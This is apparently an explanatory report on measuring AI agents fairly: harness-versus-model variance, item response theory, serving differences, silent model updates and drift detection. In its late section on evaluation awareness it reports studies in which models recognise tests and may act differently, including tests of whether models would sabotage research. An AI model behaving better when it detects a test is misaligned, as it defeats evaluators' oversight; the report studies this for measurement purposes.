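In the invented example, the overall average is 64. Model 1 averages 65, so its effect is +1, and harness A averages 62, so its effect is −2. Adding both effects to the overall average gives 63, but model 1 scored 60 in A, which leaves an interaction of −3. Across the whole table, the model effects are ±1, the harness effects ±2 and the interactions ±3. Squaring these gives variances of 1, 4 and 9, which total 14. The model accounts for 7% of the total variance, the harness for 29% and the interaction for 64%.

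Zhang and colleagues use this kind of decomposition to defend what they call the Binding Constraint Thesis. It holds that on long tasks, and among leading models of similar strength, the choice of harness often changes scores as much as the choice of model, or more. They tested it by running three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs each:

| | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
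|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The minimal harness keeps the full record of earlier steps and never retries a failed tool call. The improved one condenses the record and retries failed calls, and the full one also checks the model's work and can return to an earlier state. Changing the harness changed each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness changed the score by at most 5. The average variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance between models.

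Zhang and colleagues do not claim that this ratio holds generally, and it might not. They chose the models because their scores on a coding leaderboard were almost identical (44.6 to 45.4), so the variance between models was probably small. The harnesses are three stages of one design, and the first stage lacks features that most working products have. Without that stage, the ratio falls from 7.8 to 3.3.

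They also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt out of 200. The two runs of each combination never differed by more than one task. That is surprisingly steady, because rerunning one model in Liu and Han's larger set flipped 6 to 8% of the tasks, which would typically change a total out of 100 by two or three.

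Applying the same decomposition to the published scores of other grids gives very different answers. The later version of *Harness-Bench* has ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. The figures below leave out its two weakest models:

| Grid | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 3 models × 3 harnesses | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| *Harness-Bench*, 8 models × 7 harnesses | 31% | 28% | 41% |
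| *Finding the Right Fit*, 5 models × 4 harnesses | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| *Finding the Right Fit*, only Claude and GPT | 42% | 13% | 46% |

The interaction column also includes rerun noise, and all but the first grid come from single runs. Even so, the table shows that the answer depends heavily on which models are included. In *Finding the Right Fit*, the five models' average scores range from 7% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) to 54% (GPT-6 Astra). The harness hardly matters across models this different, but when only the two strongest are compared, the interaction is the largest part.

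The choice of harnesses matters just as much. About three quarters of the harness variance in the *Harness-Bench* row comes from one harness, Nanobot, which scored lower than the others. *AM-Bench* (2026) measured how often agents ask for clarification when a task is unclear. It found more variation between harnesses than between models, but one unusual harness accounted for 98.9% of the harness variance.

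Some of the harness variance may also have little to do with how well the agent works. *MedicalHarness* (2026) separated how often an agent delivered any answer from how good its answers were. At the median, differences in the answer rate accounted for 61% of the two parts combined.

Zhang and colleagues say that a grid would refute their thesis if, on long tasks, scores varied more between models of comparable strength than between harnesses. In *Finding the Right Fit*, scores varied more between Claude and GPT than between harnesses, but this counts against the thesis only if average scores of 41% and 54% are comparable. Zhang and colleagues admit that their definition of "comparable" is informal. If it means models with nearly equal scores, the thesis is true almost by definition. Their evidence much better supports the more modest claim that readers can't interpret a small lead of one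 model over another without knowing which harnesses produced the scores.

### Estimating separate abilities

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried to give models and harnesses separate abilities. They used item response theory, which testing companies use to compare students who sat different exams. The chance that model m in harness s solves task j is

P = σ(θ_m + θ_s − β_j)

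where θ_m is the model's ability, θ_s the harness's ability and β_j the difficulty of the task. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is 50%. The formula makes it possible to combine leaderboards that have few agents in common, as long as they share some models and some harnesses.

Ge and colleagues estimated model and harness abilities from four coding benchmarks. Model abilities ranged from −5.0 for GPT-3.5 to 3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and harness abilities ranged from −3.0 to 1.5. ForgeCode's estimated ability was 0.77 and Claude Code's was −0.71, a difference of 1.48. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task in Claude Code, the formula gives it an 81% chance, σ(1.48), in ForgeCode.

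The formula has no interaction term. It assumes that switching harnesses either helps every model or hurts every model, so it can't reproduce the invented example, in which harness B helps model 1 and hurts model 2. Ge and colleagues defend the assumption with a prediction test. They hid the results of some combinations whose model and harness both appeared elsewhere in the data. On SWE-bench Verified, the formula gave a randomly chosen success a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure 93% of the time. A formula with full access to the data reached 95%. Letting each model have its own sensitivity to harnesses didn't improve predictions.

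This is good evidence that separate abilities are useful for prediction, but weak evidence against interaction. Task difficulty alone gives 85%, so most of the success comes from knowing which tasks are hard. Of the 72 harnesses, 46 appear only once in the data, and for these the formula can't distinguish a good harness from one that happens to suit its model. Ge and colleagues also warn that the assumption may fail as developers train more models together with specialised harnesses.

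Zhang and colleagues cite this work to support their thesis, but the abilities don't settle the question. The models span 8.7 units and the harnesses 4.4, though the 15 strongest models span only 2.0. As in the grids, the answer depends on how similar the models are.

### One harness, the best harness or a grid

Evaluators can compare models in three ways, and each measures a different candidate for the true value. In the invented example, model 2 leads by 4 points when both models use harness A. Model 1 leads by 6 (70 against 64) when each model uses its best harness, and by 2 when each model's scores are averaged over both harnesses.

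Comparing models on one fixed harness is cheap, easy to repeat and hard to manipulate, and any effect the harness has on all models equally cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, because adjusting the harness for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. But a harness can also affect some models more than others, and that difference doesn't cancel, so the choice of harness can determine which model scores highest. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) tested 12 models on 3,679 questions with 26 combinations of prompt and scoring rule. One model came first in 16 combinations and another in 8, mostly by wide margins, and two others came first once each.

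Giving each model its best harness avoids lowering its score because of a poor fit. It is also closer to what users get, since they can choose a harness that suits their model. Epoch AI recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the strongest models can do. However, nobody can try every harness, and the developer's own product isn't reliably the best one. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Claude Code was Claude's best harness on two of three benchmarks, but OpenAI's Codex was never the best for GPT.

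Picking the highest score also tends to overstate performance, because some of the differences between scores are due to luck. If four harnesses are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2.5 points, the highest of the four scores will be about 2.6 points too high on average. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another. When *Harness-Bench* did this, choosing a separate harness for each model raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points over one shared harness, but barely changed the average score. Purpose-built harnesses may not help much either. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) tested an accounting harness on eight models, and only Grok-4.5's main score rose significantly, by 7.5 points.

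A full grid is the only one of the three that shows the interaction. Readers can also get the other two from it by looking up the harness they use or the best score for each model. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing at least two models in two harnesses and publishing a description of each harness. The main objection is cost. Ge and colleagues put an average run on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, so five models in four harnesses with two runs each would cost $14,000 to $20,000. Smaller grids can cost much less, and Zhang and colleagues spent $216 on theirs. A grid's average still depends on which harnesses the evaluators include, so adding one bad harness can change it.

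For a leaderboard of similar models, a small grid with reruns is therefore worth running. If one model leads in every harness, the choice of policy doesn't affect the order. If the lead changes, the order depends on the harness.

### When a low score is the dangerous error

Tests of dangerous abilities have a clearer measurand. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve more than 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The developer needs to know what the model could do for someone who elicits its abilities well, so the measurand is the model's best score with any available harness.

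If a model's true score is its best score across all harnesses, then apart from noise and faulty scoring, a test with weak elicitation can only underestimate the model, just as a leak in a bottle can only shorten the measured neutron lifetime. According to Starace, METR treats its own time horizons as reasonable lower bounds for this reason. METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time on harnesses for two of its models and less on the others.

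When two harnesses disagree, evaluators should therefore check the higher score and, if it holds up, use it instead of the average. To check it, they should rerun the higher-scoring harness and read the transcripts of its successes to rule out luck, copied solutions and lenient scoring. If Claude's Terminal-Bench scores had come from the hacking test, the 57% in OpenHands would have put the model over the limit, while the average of 41% would have wrongly suggested that it was safe.

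Two low scores that agree are much less reassuring, because both harnesses may fail to bring out what the model can do. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness for small models that run on a laptop. The harness counts a task as finished only after its own checks on the files have passed. One model with about two billion parameters scored 0.82 out of 1 in this harness and no more than 0.27 in any of three existing ones. In the existing harnesses, 53 of the model's 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although they were allowed at least 90. Wang and Huang were testing their own product, but the early stops show that the low scores came largely from runs that ended before the task was done.

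Even the connection to the model can change the score. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the standard one.

Evaluators can allow for weak elicitation by setting the limit for a test result below the level they consider dangerous, but the right margin is hard to choose. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which better elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified from 33% to 62%. A margin that large would put many harmless models over the limit.

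Evaluators also cannot assume that stronger models will need a smaller margin. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses. Starace had predicted the same before collecting data, but on the harder questions the strongest Anthropic model varied the most. Evaluators therefore need to remeasure the effect of better elicitation for each new model, on tasks close to the ability they are worried about.

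## Whether both harnesses tested the same model

Anyone comparing two harnesses assumes that both ran the same model. Physicists can safely make the equivalent assumption about neutrons, because those in Grenoble in 1989 were identical to those in Los Alamos today. But the company that hosts an AI model decides what the model's name refers to, so two harnesses that request the same name may get different models.

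Suppose evaluators run harness A on a model M₁ and, a month later, harness B on a model M₂ with the same name. The gap between the scores is then

S(M₁, A) − S(M₂, B) = [S(M₁, A) − S(M₁, B)] + [S(M₁, B) − S(M₂, B)]

The first bracket is the effect of the harness, and the second is the effect of the change in the model. We can't separate them using only the two scores.

The assumption can fail in four ways:

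- The host replaces the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.
- The host keeps the weights but changes the serving, which includes the hardware, software, length limits and safety filters.
- The harness changes between runs because its developers have updated it.
- Nothing changes, but the model behaves differently in one harness because the setting looks like a test.

### New weights under an old name

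DeepSeek has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, count ten documented releases under this name in 19 months. Such a name is an alias for whichever version the provider currently offers. Many providers also sell dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined had some kind of versioned name, but only two published a list of which version each alias stands for. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they reached was the one the provider had evaluated.

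Even a model name with a version number can come to refer to a different model. Facchini (2026) reports in *Auditing a Moving Target* that on 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Google announced the change in its changelog, but the model's responses don't show it. Evaluators who tested gemini-3.7-flash with one harness in September and another in late October could have compared two different models without noticing.

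Resellers add a further risk, because the model they provide may not be the one they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Real Money, Fake Models* that 187 research papers had used 17 unofficial services claiming to sell access to well-known models. Of the 24 models they tested from three of these services, 11 failed a check that identifies a model from its answers. A failed check does not prove that the seller substituted another model, but performance could differ greatly from that of the official service. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on a set of medical questions through Google and about 37% through each reseller.

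### The same weights on different servers

Downloadable weights don't solve the problem if another company runs them. Epoch AI tested several open models through different hosts and kept everything else the same. The models were gpt-oss-120b at its three levels of reasoning effort, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2. Epoch AI averaged four runs of GPQA-Diamond for each combination of model and host. Scores differed between hosts for every model, though by varying amounts, and Epoch AI found several faults:

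- Some hosts, including DeepInfra and Parasail, refused requests that arrived too quickly. This mostly affected GLM-4.6 when Epoch AI reached the hosts through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. Unresolved errors counted as wrong answers, which lowered the scores substantially.
- AtlasCloud, Mancer and Fireworks returned some empty or cut-off answers that had not reached the length limit.
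- SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut answers off at a lower limit than they advertised, even when Epoch AI had requested a higher one.
- Some hosts' limits were too low for the test. Epoch AI left these out, because gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA-Diamond.
- Amazon Bedrock did not correctly receive the reasoning setting for gpt-oss from OpenRouter.

A few answers also ran past a ten-minute time limit, or repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

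If a model would solve 80% of the questions but the host rejects 5% of them, it scores 0.95 × 80% = 76% unless the evaluators resolve the errors first. Cut-off answers are harder to catch because they may look like ordinary wrong answers.

The hosts had more trouble with GLM-4.6, which was new, than with the established Qwen3. Epoch AI notes that hosts usually fix such bugs over time. A harness run in the week of a model's release can therefore produce lower scores than an equally good one run a month later.

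Similar faults occur on model developers' own servers. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problems looked like normal variation at first.

Hosts may also run the same weights differently on purpose. They can store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which can change the answers. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI states the precision it uses. Microsoft's Azure runs OpenAI's models with added content filters that OpenAI's own interface does not have.

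### Different answers at fixed settings

Even a host that changes nothing can return different answers to the same request. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose its most probable next word, so its answers should be identical, but often they aren't. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab. Servers process each request in a batch with other users' requests, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. The chips round after each addition, so the order affects the result. If we keep three digits, for example, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum rounds back to 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.00 + 0.008, which rounds to 1.01.

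When two words are almost equally likely, a difference this small can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation on several types of chip. It was negligible for words with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8.

This kind of variation is mostly random error and part of the rerun baseline, but changing the serving software can cause a systematic error. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which changing only this software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

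### How often hosted models change

The best-known study of drift tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found large differences in mathematics and code. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the study compared openly different versions.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes that hosts had not announced. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, each of which is one model at one host. They recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible first words of its reply. These probabilities always fluctuate a little, so the team counted only shifts far outside an endpoint's usual range. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with downloadable weights and none at OpenAI. Two hosts replied to questions about the changes, but neither would give details.

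This is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes are equally likely at any time, the chance of one during a week-long comparison is less than 2%, while the chance of at least one over a year is 58%. Drift is therefore a much bigger problem for leaderboards that combine old and new results than for a short controlled study. The method can't distinguish new weights from new serving software, and a change it detects may not affect a benchmark score.

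Even a dated version of an OpenAI model may behave differently a year later. Facchini gave GPT-4.1 the same prompts in September 2025 and September 2026, with 5,400 requests each time. The model decided how much to invest in a start-up, and the prompts differed only in the founder's name, gender and university. In 2026, the model's preference for founders from elite universities was about a fifth smaller, and its preference for French names over White American ones had disappeared. A joint test of nine such effects gives p = 0.005. Another run five weeks later showed no detectable further change, so ordinary variation between runs is an unlikely explanation.

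The evidence is inconclusive, because none of the nine effects changed significantly on its own in the strictest test, and the 2025 responses don't include a record of which version produced them. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect an unchanged model's output, but Facchini found no record of such a change in this period. Because the study measured bias, it also doesn't show whether a benchmark score would have changed.

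Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. Facchini notes that this promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a fixed Claude version began refusing two questions it had previously answered, and concluded that fixing a model's weights does not guarantee fixed behavior.

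### When the harness changes

When a change to the harness makes results worse, users often blame the model. In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its coding products. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and told the model to keep its messages short. A test without the instruction to keep messages short showed that it had lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. People who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected.

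Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, isolated the effect of harness updates by testing 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's command-line coding tool, with the same model. They ran the model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, on their own server so that nobody else could change it. They tested each release twice on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of ten minutes per task.

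The releases solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks, with no significant trend over time (p = 0.23). One of the earliest releases had the highest score. Token use per task rose by more than 70%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. One update, which rewrote the search tools and changed how the harness presents their results, raised token use by 52% but left the success rate at 26%.

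Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the changes in success rate across releases to the harness, because the two runs of each release agreed on 87.7% of the tasks. But the runs still disagreed on about six of the 50 tasks. If those disagreements are random, the average of two runs has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the scores of 35 equally good releases would typically span about 10 points. The actual span was 16 points, so some releases were probably better than others, but by less than 16 points. The ten-minute limit may also have lowered the scores of later releases, which needed more steps.

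The Qwen Code project published about ten releases a week, including previews, and OpenCode published 18. Many such tools update themselves, so a comparison that lasts several days can include more than one version of the same harness. Evaluators can prevent this by turning off updates and recording the exact version. Epoch AI plans to link each of its benchmark runs to the exact revision of its code.

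### When the model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring neutron lifetimes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models to distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use. For every model, the best classifier had an AUROC above 0.7, meaning that it rated a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real prompt more than 70% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. The models therefore represent the difference internally, but this doesn't show that it affects their behaviour.

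The harness affects how often models express such a suspicion. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes tests of whether models would sabotage research. AISI compared Petri, an existing tool for testing model behaviour, with its own improved harness. Models in AISI's harness mentioned less often that they might be in a test. AISI also asked models which of two transcripts looked more like a test. The models could hardly distinguish AISI's harness from real use on ordinary tasks, but they still found it more test-like on sabotage tasks.

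If a model behaves better in the harness that it recognises as a test, the gap between the harnesses is a real difference in behaviour. But on a well-known benchmark, the model may recognise the test from the tasks in any harness. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists recalling SWE-bench as one of the ways models recognise tests. If this recognition changed the score equally in both harnesses, it would be a shared error.

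### Choosing the order of the runs

Evaluators can cancel some kinds of drift by alternating the harnesses. Suppose two harnesses, A and B, are equally good, but the model's score rises by 1 point a day. If the evaluators use A on the first two days and B on the next two, A's scores are 0 and 1 point above the starting level and B's are 2 and 3, so B appears to be 2 points better. If they instead use A on the first and last days and B on the two days between, A gets 0 and 3 and B gets 1 and 2, so both average 1.5.

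The second order works because the average date is the same for both harnesses. It therefore cancels a steady change, but not every sudden or accelerating one:

| Change in the score on days 1 to 4 | False lead of B in order A, A, B, B | False lead of B in order A, B, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| Steady: 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Accelerating: 0, 1, 4, 9 | 6 | −2 |
| Jump after day 1: 0, 4, 4, 4 | 2 | 2 |
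| Jump after day 2: 0, 0, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Jump after day 3: 0, 0, 0, 4 | 2 | −2 |

Switching harnesses more often reduces the false gap that drift can create. Over eight days, the order A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B cancels the steady and the accelerating change in the table, and it limits the false gap from a single 4-point jump to 1 point. Repeating each harness also makes drift easier to notice, because A's later scores will differ from its earlier ones by more than the rerun baseline.

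In one part of Facchini's study, every model judged six start-ups in the same order, so differences between the start-ups could not be separated from changes during the run.

The simplest solution is to start each task in both harnesses at the same time. A change in the model, whether gradual or sudden, then affects both scores about equally. The harnesses must use the same host, though it may still send their requests to different servers. If the harnesses share an account, together they may reach its request limit sooner.

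### Keeping the model fixed

Evaluators have more control if they download the weights and record a hash, a short code computed from the files. If anyone changes the files, the hash will almost certainly change too. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each version it runs by a hash and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall found no other provider or host that does this.

Dated versions are the next best choice for models without downloadable weights. They aren't affected when a provider points an alias to a different model, but the provider can still change how it serves them and will eventually retire them. Of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same route a year later, and OpenAI has scheduled its shutdown for 14 January 2027. Physicists can always obtain more neutrons, but after that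 date nobody outside OpenAI will be able to repeat the measurement on GPT-4.1.

Evaluators can also run an unchanged reference model alongside the one they are testing. If they run the reference model on their own machine with fixed weights and its score in harness A suddenly drops, the harness, the tasks or the test environment must have changed. This check can't detect changes made by the tested model's host. Evaluators also can't reliably use the size of the drop to correct the tested model's score, because the same harness can affect the two models differently.

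To detect a change at the host, evaluators can send the hosted model a few fixed prompts, without a harness, before and after each set of runs. The hourly test by Chauvin and colleagues would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the endpoints they tried on OpenRouter return the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports tests on 131 endpoints of a method that needs only the model's answers. If either method detects a change, the evaluators should repeat the runs in both harnesses.

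Evaluators can rule out a change in the model by running fixed weights on their own machines, with the same serving software and settings for both harnesses. Ben Sghaier and colleagues did this, so a change in the model can't explain the differences between their 35 releases. Their reruns still varied, and a model with fixed weights could still recognise a test. For hosted models, a change is unlikely to explain the gap between scores if both harnesses ran at the same time through the same host and the gap is much larger than the rerun baseline.
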